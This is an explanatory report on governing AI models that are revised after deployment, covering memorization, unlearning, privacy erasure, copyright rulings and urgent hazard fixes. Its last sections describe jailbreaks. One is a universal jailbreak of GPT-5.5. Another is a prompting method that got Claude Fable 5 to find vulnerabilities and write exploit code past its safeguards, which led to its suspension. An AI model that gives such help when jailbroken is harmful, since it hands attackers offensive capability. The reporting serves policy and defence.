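# Governing AI models that must be revised continuously after deployment

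## Why a deployed model keeps having to change

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training sets using an enormous collection of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic deploy these models by running them on servers and letting the public use them through an app or a programming interface. The companies soon face demands to change the models. People ask them to remove personal data, publishers object to copied books and articles, and researchers find that a model will help with something dangerous.

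Each demand may call for a revision, which is any change to the deployed model or the software around it that can alter what users receive. A patch is a narrow revision that meets one demand or a small batch of them. Governing these revisions means deciding which demands a provider must meet and how fast, how it should test each patch, what records it must keep, and when a regulator should treat the result as a new model. Most of these decisions would be routine if a model stored its training text the way a database stores records.

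### How weights hold information

An administrator can delete one customer's row from a database and leave the others as they were, because each record is stored in its own place. Training does not store documents separately in a model. For each batch of text, the training process has the model predict each next token, measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Any passage can change a large share of the weights, and later passages change the same weights again. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a meeting between machine-learning researchers and data protection regulators, points out that deleting a document from the training collection has no effect on a model that has already learned from it.

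The weights are also much too small to hold all the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. The paper also mentions a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 or so tokens. (This figure is rough because the measurement comes from far smaller models.) Most training text therefore survives only as a contribution to general patterns.

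Some training text can still be recovered from a model nearly word for word. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, separates memorization, where the weights hold a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces that text. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, to count an extraction, because a shorter match could be chance. In earlier work, Cooper and colleagues got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly word for word the entire first Harry Potter book, which is more than 300 pages long. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which large models memorized a sequence after a single exposure, so a provider can't assume that only famous, often-repeated texts carry this risk.

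According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), which draws on earlier experiments, a memorized paragraph has no single location in a model's weights. Many small triggers in the preceding text each bring back part of it, and the model's general language ability fills the gaps. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, also found memorization spread across the model, with peaks in the lower layers, but one of their results seems to conflict with this. In a one-billion-weight model, they set to zero a very small number of the weights that had contributed most to memorizing a sample of passages. The model stopped reproducing those passages, and its predictions on other text hardly got worse.

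This helps a provider less than it seems to, because someone who asks for deletion wants one item removed and everything else left unchanged. The intervention stopped recall across the whole sample at once, and in the smaller models switching off a single component was enough, which suggests that it disabled a shared mechanism for reciting text. Eichin and colleagues also leave open how the intervention affects the model's other predictions.

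Facts are harder to find in the training text than passages. A person's address can appear in dozens of formats, and some information can be inferred from the text without being stated in it. Gray and Smith give the example of two sentences, one saying that Lucy will be at John's house on Saturday and the other that John's house is in Washington. Together they reveal that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, but a search for that statement would find nothing to delete.

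### The parts of a deployed service

A deployed service wraps the model's weights in other software. The provider can revise any layer of the service if, for example, a chatbot starts giving out a private person's home address.

The quickest fix is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider puts before every conversation. A new line takes minutes to add and can change the model's tone, its rules or the subjects it will discuss. But the system prompt is a poor tool for keeping the address private. Liu (2024) observes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that an instruction to keep quiet about an obscure person has to describe the secret accurately, and the model may then leak it from the instruction.

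The address may have come from document retrieval. Many services search a document store or the web and give the model the results along with the user's question. In this case deletion works as it does in a database, because once the provider removes the document, the search no longer returns it for the model to quote. The provider also has to remove copies and paraphrases elsewhere in the store. None of these removals changes the model's weights.

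Safety classifiers are separate models that check requests or answers and block some of them. The provider could also have one block any answer that contains the address. Revising a classifier changes which conversations go through, and a badly drawn rule also blocks harmless ones, such as a question about a shop on the same street. The researchers at the July 2025 meeting that Gray and Smith summarise agreed that developers mostly relied on filters of this general kind. At least one objected that users can get round a filter, and that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs.

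An adapter is a small set of additional weights that the provider trains while leaving the main ones frozen. It can teach the model a new style, a specialist subject or a habit of refusing certain questions, and the provider can detach it if it causes trouble. The address would still be in the main weights. Adapters also store text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter on a model of 1.5 billion weights held about 2 bits per adapter weight. A company that trains an adapter on its customers' emails can therefore receive deletion requests that cover the adapter too.

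The last option is to change the main weights, either by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of data) or by altering selected weights directly. Researchers call this unlearning when the purpose is to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Only changing the main weights can remove what they hold, but it also has the widest side effects, because every answer passes through them. Participants at the same meeting warned that removing knowledge about bioweapons could lower a model's performance in science generally, or even in essay writing. That risk helps to explain why unlearning had stayed in the laboratory. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found no commercial product that openly offered it.

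### Who asks for changes, and for what

AI developers receive many requests from people to delete data about them. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide for 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 at least in part. Many presumably concerned accounts and chat histories, which are stored in ordinary databases. OpenAI has a separate form for requests about the model's answers, and its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lists inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or outdated information as possible grounds. The person making the request need not be a customer. Anthropic's notice on model training acknowledges that people who never registered may have privacy rights over data about them.

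A deletion request specifies exactly whom it concerns, but the provider must work out every form in which the information might surface. Such requests are seldom emergencies, but European privacy law requires action without "undue delay". Providers do not promise success. In an archived privacy policy, Anthropic says it will make "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal information in the model's answers, but warns that the complexity of the technology may make this impossible.

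Copyright claims come from rights holders, typically publishers or authors with lawyers. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles. Such a claim can specify the exact text of each work, which makes it the most precise demand a provider is likely to get, at least for verbatim copies. Liu notes that a newspaper can't list every quotation or retelling of its articles. How quickly a claim is resolved depends on negotiation and the courts, and the two sides may also disagree about whether the model memorized the work. Cooper wrote the note on extraction because would-be plaintiffs wanted to cite a study that had counted matches as short as five words to conclude that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

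A newly discovered hazard can require a change to the model even when nobody has a legal right to demand one. An outside researcher, a user, a government agency or the provider's own staff may find that the model gives usable help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the danger lasts as long as the model keeps giving that help. These changes are the most urgent and the least precisely specified. Nobody can list the training documents that taught the model the dangerous skill, so engineers work from a description of the behaviour and a set of test questions. One widely used set, WMDP, has about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, and engineers use a low score as a proxy for the absence of hazardous knowledge.

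Liu divides the motives for unlearning into access revocation, where someone takes back data that the provider had in effect borrowed, and model correction, where the provider repairs a fault. Privacy and copyright demands fall under revocation and may require proof that the data's influence is gone. Hazards fall under correction, and people often accept a model that tests as safe enough. The distinction affects which layer of the service a provider should revise. Gray and Smith stress that blocking an output is no substitute for removing data when the law concerns what a model learned from, and that removing the data doesn't guarantee the model will never produce the output.

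### One provider's year

A hypothetical provider runs one popular model. Each month it receives 40 deletion requests that concern the model itself, and each quarter it receives two copyright claims. In May, a researcher urgently reports that phrasing questions a certain way gets the model to explain how to make a toxic gas. Over the year, the provider receives 489 demands: 480 deletion requests, eight copyright claims and one hazard report.

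The cleanest response to any of the 488 data claims would be to retrain the model from scratch without the disputed data. Suppose that one training run takes three months and costs 100 million dollars. Both figures are plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that training times for leading models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and it estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth doing. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the group's cost estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

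On these assumptions, a run for every demand would cost the provider about 49 billion dollars a year. The 100 million dollars assumed for each run covers only the final run, so it already excludes the earlier research, much of which a provider that has its recipe could skip when repeating a run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that developers use most of their research computing on experiments and on models they never release. Even with unlimited chips, every demand would still wait three months, including the one about the toxic gas, and another 120 deletion requests and two copyright claims would arrive in that time.

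Liu suggested that a company could retrain less often by collecting requests and satisfying them all at a yearly retraining. For the invented provider, the average wait would be nine months, and a request that arrived just after the cut-off would wait twelve months for the next run to start and three more for it to finish. Gray and Smith report that researchers they convened had other doubts: removing a lot of data at once may weaken the model in unexpected places, and companies with mature products may prefer to update an existing model rather than build a new one.

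A shorter cycle is more realistic. *ICCU* (2026), a proposal for handling continuous deletion requests, assumes that a provider collects requests and processes them in periodic rounds. If the hypothetical provider patches its weights monthly, a request waits about two weeks on average for its round to begin, plus the time for testing. The hazard is too urgent for that, so the provider puts a filter in place the same day and prepares a special patch. By December it has made 13 patches to the weights, each on top of the last.

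This is where the demands stop being separate problems. The August patch has to remove what people asked for in August, and it also has to leave the removals of January to July in force. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, state the requirement as a formula. Let $L_i$ be the loss that patch $i$ tried to reduce, a measure of how far the model still is from having forgotten that patch's forget set (the data whose influence the patch should remove). Let $\theta_i$ be the weights just after patch $i$. When a later patch $k$ produces new weights $\theta$, they should satisfy

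$$|L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_i)| \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i < k,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a small tolerance. The limit applies in both directions. If $L_i$ rises, some of the forgotten material is coming back. If it falls much further, the patch is erasing more than anyone asked for, and the model's ordinary abilities may suffer.

Each patch must preserve every earlier removal, so the number of checks grows faster than the number of patches. The second patch requires one check and the thirteenth requires twelve, for a total of 78 over the year. If the provider had made a separate patch for each of its 489 demands, it would have needed 119,316 checks.

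Many of those checks would also lack the data they need. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) describes a setting for image generators in which the provider discards each item after carrying out the request to delete it, yet the final model must behave as though it had never seen any of the deleted items. If the provider kept the items for later testing, it would be storing data that people had asked it to delete. Hazards are easier to test for because the provider can keep the test questions. *FIT to Forget* (2026) notes that most existing work considers only a single request, so it doesn't address this situation.

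The standard for approving patches can also let small losses add up. Suppose the provider releases a patch whenever the new version scores no more than half a percent below the previous version on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If all 13 patches lowered the score by the full half percent, the December model would score more than 6 percent below the January one, and 489 separate patches at the same rate would take away over nine-tenths of the score. This is a worst case, because many patches may not lower the score and the provider can also compare each version with January's original. But these comparisons detect only changes in what the benchmark measures. A model's safety alignment, its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully and follow the developer's rules, might weaken while its scores in mathematics and reading stay level. The central question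 for anyone who governs such a model is whether it can become unacceptable through a long sequence of patches that each met the standard.

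## What privacy and copyright claims require of a trained model

A privacy or copyright claim can concern the stored training data, the answers users receive, the weights, or models the provider trains later. Courts and regulators disagree about when a claim applies to the weights. The hypothetical provider treated each of its 488 data claims as a reason to change the weights. If claims seldom apply to the weights, the provider can answer most of them with deletions and filters, and it needs only a few patches instead of a long sequence.

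### The right to erasure

In Europe, people request deletion under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A request needs one of six grounds, four of which matter for AI training: the controller used the data unlawfully, the controller no longer needs it, the person has withdrawn consent, or the person objects and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. Objection is the most likely ground for text gathered from the web, because developers rarely have the consent of everyone the text mentions. They usually rely instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own reasons against those people's interests.

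The right to erasure does not apply where the controller needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation, public health, legal claims, or research and archiving that erasure would seriously impair. A former minister who wants a chatbot to stop mentioning a bribery conviction therefore has a weaker case than a private person who wants it to stop giving out a home address. Technical difficulty is not an exception. Article 17 mentions available technology and cost only for the separate duty to tell other organisations about a request after publishing the data.

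The controller must erase the data without undue delay, and Article 12 gives it one month to tell the person what it has done. It may take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, provided that it explains the delay within the first month. These limits are hard to meet by changing the model's weights. Yearly retraining is far too slow, with an average wait of nine months. Monthly patching is faster, but a request that arrives just after a round has started must wait a month for the next round and then for testing, so the provider would often need the extension.

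### Whether weights contain personal data

Data protection law applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models store none. It reasoned that no weight or group of weights refers to an identifiable person, and that the system generates any name in an answer afresh. It thought that attacks to extract training data generally took too much effort to change this. The authority concluded that people could demand erasure or correction of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not of the model itself, and that unlawful training did not make later use of the model unlawful.

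At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, considered whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous and so outside the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that the answer depends on the model. The Board wrote that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, it is very unlikely that anyone will extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. A model built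 to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

The Hamburg authority looked for a record of the person inside the model, while the Board asks whether anyone can extract the information. The evidence on memorization supports a premise of each position. A memorized paragraph has no single location in the weights, but models can reproduce whole books nearly word for word. The Board's test better matches what privacy law protects people against. A compressed file also contains no legible name, but it isn't anonymous, because the name can be recovered. California's legislature took a similar approach in 2024, when it amended the state's privacy statute to say that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

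The price of this test is that the legal status of a model becomes an empirical question, with an answer that can change. As the EDPB requires regulators to consider new technology, a model that passes in January can fail in June because somebody has published a better extraction method. If the provider has also made five patches by then, the weights in June are no longer the ones it tested. Nor does a filter settle the matter, since the assessment has to cover direct access to the model as well as queries. (The Board does accept that the risks differ between a model open to the public and one that only employees can reach.)

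The Board says little about what erasing data from a model's weights would involve. It restates the Article 17 right to erasure without describing a method. It lists unlearning among its "mitigating measures", which are extra safeguards that help a developer show that its legitimate interests outweigh other people's. For instance, people could report memorized data and the prompts that reveal it, and the developer could then reproduce the problem and try to unlearn the data. The Board describes such measures as going beyond legal duties but adds that the GDPR may require them in some circumstances, so a developer and a complainant could each cite the Opinion in their favour. The Opinion doesn't bind courts, but a national authority that departs from it can face a binding decision from the Board.

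### What companies do with requests

Companies have mostly settled on handling erasure requests without changing the model's weights. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, describes how privacy teams delete the source data wherever they store it and exclude the person from future training runs, fine-tuning jobs and feedback loops, but do not retrain models that have already learned from the data. Kota argues that a company can guarantee and audit exclusion today, while unlearning is not yet reliable enough to support a legal claim of compliance. This defence applies only if the original training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model isn't memorizing or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would reconsider retraining at a planned refresh. Kota says the position has not been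 tested in enforcement.

Part of the argument for leaving the weights alone is that one person's influence is already diluted across billions of them. That is true on average, but large models can memorize a sequence after a single exposure, so we can infer little from the average about any one person. The argument therefore depends on testing for leaks, and testing a general sample of training text won't show whether the model has memorized the particular address in the request.

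Excluding data from future training helps only if the provider later trains a model from scratch. If the provider keeps updating the same base model, as Gray and Smith describe for mature products, every update starts from weights trained on the deleted data. The provider's records could show a completed request for years while the information remained in the model. The provider must also keep enough information about the excluded person to recognise them in the next web crawl and to tell them apart from others with the same name.

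In the meantime, filters keep the data out of answers, but they can block too much. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, or block it without blocking everything else about the person. Later that year ChatGPT began stopping whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

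In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad recommend combining filters for everyday safety with exact or certified unlearning for requests with legal weight, since such unlearning leaves a record that the provider can defend in an audit. They also warn that unlearning can meet the usual technical standard and still leave correlations that allow someone to identify the person.

### Orders to delete whole models

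Regulators can act without waiting for a request, and they have broader powers than individuals. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, European authorities may fine it, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase part of the training set. Where partial erasure is impossible, the EDPB says, they may order the deletion of the whole set, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and a regulator may take into account that the developer could fix the problem by retraining. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before it is used, the EDPB considers that the earlier unlawful processing should not affect that use.

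The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has used that power to require companies to delete models. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up what it made from data it should not have used.

An early example concerned Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. In 2017 the company added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users, although its help page suggested that they had to opt in. The FTC also alleged that the company had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition software for other businesses, and that it had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum settled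 in January 2021, and the FTC made the order final that May. The company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It had 90 days to delete its numerical descriptions of the faces of users who had not expressly consented, as well as every model and algorithm it had developed, wholly or partly, with biometric information from the app's users. It had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a sworn statement.

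Because of the words "wholly or partly", the FTC did not have to settle the question that divided Hamburg from the Board. It did not need to show that anyone could extract a face from the software, only that the faces had been used to make it. It obtained similar terms in 2022 from the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops. None of these products was a general language model. If the same wording were applied to one, the developer would have to withdraw an entire service because of a fault in one dataset, and presumably every patched version too, because each descends from the affected weights. Hutson and colleagues argue that the remedy should match the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser violations and deletion of the model for serious ones.

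### What a privacy claim changes

European law may move towards what companies already do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Another covers sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remains in a training set or model despite efforts to keep it out. A developer that found such data would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead keep the data from reaching outputs or third parties, which would make suppression a lawful substitute for removal in those cases. The proposal would also strengthen individual claims by giving people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI, with no weighing of interests. The European Parliament and the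 Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the amendments, and either can change them.

Under the GDPR without those amendments, a valid erasure request requires the provider to delete the data it still stores, including copies in fine-tuning sets, document stores and logs. The provider must also stop the service from disclosing the data, which even the Hamburg authority accepts. It must change the weights if someone could obtain the person's data from them by reasonably likely means, though the Board has not said which technique would be enough. It must also leave the data out of the next model. Of the hypothetical provider's 480 yearly requests, all valid ones therefore require deletion and exclusion, but only those where a test can extract the person's data from the model require a patch. By contrast, an order like Everalbum's requires the provider to delete the weights,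 whatever they contain.

### Copyright complaints without a file to remove

Copyright law already has a fast procedure for removing unwanted copies online. Under a 1998 US statute, a website that hosts users' uploads avoids paying damages if it promptly removes a file after receiving a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and where the copy is, usually by web address. The host deletes that file and leaves the rest of the site as it was. If the uploader objects, the host restores the file within 14 working days unless the claimant sues. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar system.

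Notice and takedown is poorly suited to copyright claims against a model's weights. The claimant can't identify where a novel is stored in the weights, and the provider can't remove that one novel and restore it two weeks later. Hosts also follow the procedure in exchange for protection from liability for what their users upload, whereas a model's developer chose and copied the training data itself.

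The EU has also created a complaints procedure for AI developers, though a looser one. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, which requires developers to have a copyright policy. Companies that sign the copyright chapter commit to naming a contact for rights holders and accepting electronic complaints from them or from their collecting societies, which license works for many creators. Complaints must be precise and substantiated. The company must handle each one diligently and within a reasonable time, unless it is manifestly unfounded or repeats one the company has already answered.

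Such complaints concern breaches of the chapter's other commitments. Signatories promise to respect machine-readable refusals when they crawl the web, not to bypass paywalls, to exclude known piracy sites and to take measures against infringing outputs. A newspaper can therefore complain that a signatory crawled its site despite a refusal, or that a chatbot reproduces its articles. The chapter does not commit signatories to removing a work from existing weights, and it sets no fixed length for "reasonable time". A rights holder who wants the weights changed has to go to court.

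### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both through its models' memorization of the lyrics and through the models' answers to users.

Simple requests were enough to obtain the lyrics from the models, without deceptive prompting, according to the translated passages in Taylor Wessing (2025). From this the court inferred that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models, and considered it unnecessary to establish how memorization works in detail. EU law gives authors control over reproduction by any means and in any form, so it did not matter that the models held the words as probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the finding that the probabilities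 of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%".

OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyse them automatically. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data but not to training itself. The judges reasoned that a copy that remains in the finished model serves no further analysis. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who typed the prompts.

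Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court mistook the statistical traces of training for fixed copies and so undermined the exception. The objection has some force for ordinary training text, which only contributes to the general patterns the model retains, but it is weaker for these lyrics. If a model gives each correct token a probability $p$, it writes a passage of $n$ tokens correctly in one attempt with probability $p^n$. For 100 tokens, this is about 37% when $p$ is 0.99 and less than one in $10^{30}$ when $p$ is 0.5. At 0.5 the passage has left only a trace in the model, but at 0.99 almost anyone who asks a few times will get the full passage.

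According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, the order requires OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* notes that OpenAI must also disclose information, with damages to follow. The court accepted that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still made the developer responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a company might comply by combining internal guidelines, filters, licences and retraining of future versions. A filter affects only the outputs, so if the weights themselves are a copy, the provider still has that copy and would have to change the weights, obtain a licence or perhaps move the model to servers outside Germany. OpenAI announced that it would appeal.

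GEMA may want a licence most of all. In a parallel case against the music generator Suno, it sought fees for both training and outputs, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. In its 2026 ruling on that case, the Munich court again found that memorization in the model was infringement, and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard part of the original, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, from a journalists' union. The court also found that Suno had obtained the songs unlawfully by getting round YouTube's download restrictions.

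### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that Getty Images, a photo agency, had brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claims during the trial because it could not show that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had in effect imported an "infringing copy" by supplying the model to British users. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights had never contained or reproduced Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about early versions that had generated its watermark, and Stability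 did not have to change the weights.

The two courts described weights in opposite ways, which The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* treats as a direct contradiction, but they had different cases in front of them. GEMA could show that the model output the lyrics. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying, not that the weights stored its photographs. If a claimant proved that an image generator had memorized particular photographs, the English courts would face a question that the Getty judgment did not have to answer. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

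### Pirated books and American law

The largest payment so far came in the settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which does not require the company to delete, retrain or patch any model. Three authors had sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, but he sent the claim over Anthropic's collection of more than seven million pirated books towards trial. The company settled for 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars for each of some 480,000 works, and Alsup gave preliminary approval that September. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with its copies of them. The settlement covers only past conduct, so authors can still sue over infringing outputs or future training.

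Other American claimants want more. The New York Times, for example, has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models under a statute that lets courts destroy infringing copies, so its request depends largely on whether a model is such a copy. Taylor Wessing point out that the ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another 2025 case about books, does not analyze that question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies, including Anthropic in *Bartz*.) They consider this the most likely result under current law, but unsatisfying as policy. More than a hundred suits are pending.

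If they are right, the legal status of the weights could change with each revision. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of each token in a memorized passage from 0.99 to 0.9. The chance of producing 100 tokens correctly in one attempt falls from 37% to about 0.003%, and the provider can argue that the copy is gone. Later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might raise the probabilities again. Under a test based on extraction, the provider would then have a copy once more, even though it had not used the book again.

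### What a copyright claim changes

The EU's Court of Justice could settle some of these questions for all member states, but it may decide its first case on generative AI on the issue of retrieval. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges without binding them, recommended that they decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on these articles. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, a limit that recalls *Bartz*. Szpunar warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

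The main advice in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) concerns articles that the chatbot fetches from the web to answer a question. Facts are free to use, but an answer may infringe copyright if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. It also matters whether the chatbot got round a paywall. In the Advocate General's view, the provider is liable if such use is inherent in its business or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against it. The court has not yet ruled. If it agrees, a provider could comply by changing what the service retrieves and how closely it paraphrases, without changing the model's weights.

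A provider must delete pirated files from its stored data, as Anthropic agreed to do. It must prevent its model's outputs from recognisably reproducing protected wording, whether the words come from the weights or from a retrieved page. It must train the next model on lawful sources and, in the EU, respect rightsholders' refusals or buy a licence. Only the Munich court has held that the memorized copy in the weights is itself an infringement, and its reasoning covers works that simple prompts can reproduce. Such an order still applies when the provider releases a new version. German courts can fine a company up to 250,000 euros for each breach, so if the order survives the appeal, OpenAI will have to check every later model it serves in Germany for the same nine songs.

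## How newly found hazards force urgent changes

A newly found hazard may leave a provider only hours to respond, whereas European privacy law gives it a month or more to answer a request, and a copyright case can last for years. The hazard is often a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards so that it gives help it is meant to refuse. In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a model three days after its release, while the government and the developer still disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

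### From report to repair

An urgent change usually begins with a report from outside the company. The provider tries to reproduce the result, because the report may be mistaken or the model's answer may be useless, and then judges how serious it is. If the danger is real, the provider temporarily restricts the service by blocking a class of requests, limiting who can use the model or withdrawing it. Its engineers then build a more precise safeguard and retest the model to see whether the safeguard stops the original technique and its variants, and how many harmless requests it blocks. At some point the provider must also tell the authorities.

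Reporting a jailbreak to a model's developer may not lead to a fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Developers listen to its findings, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak.

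Providers should expect many such reports, so the hypothetical provider's single hazard report in a year looks optimistic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

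### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The safety of the public version therefore depended on its safeguards.

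Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the Treasury Secretary, though others dispute this. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models.

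Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). The directive took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm advised businesses to search their software for aliases (stable model names that a provider can point to different versions) and fallback rules that might still send requests to the suspended models.

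Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons is secondhand. According to CNAS, officials had heard from Amazon and several other companies, called their source a "highly credible trusted partner", and issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. It called the order disproportionate and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt every frontier model release.

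Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same things and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could have got everything in the report from models that stayed online, so the suspension did not keep any of it from them.

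This objection is strong if officials feared the particular answers in the report, but less so if they feared what those answers implied about the safeguards. A technique that gets a model to do something harmless but forbidden might, with more work, get it to do something dangerous, and these safeguards restricted access to an exceptionally capable hacking tool. Anthropic answers that the technique never came close to those capabilities. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin, and it says the bypass fell within that margin.

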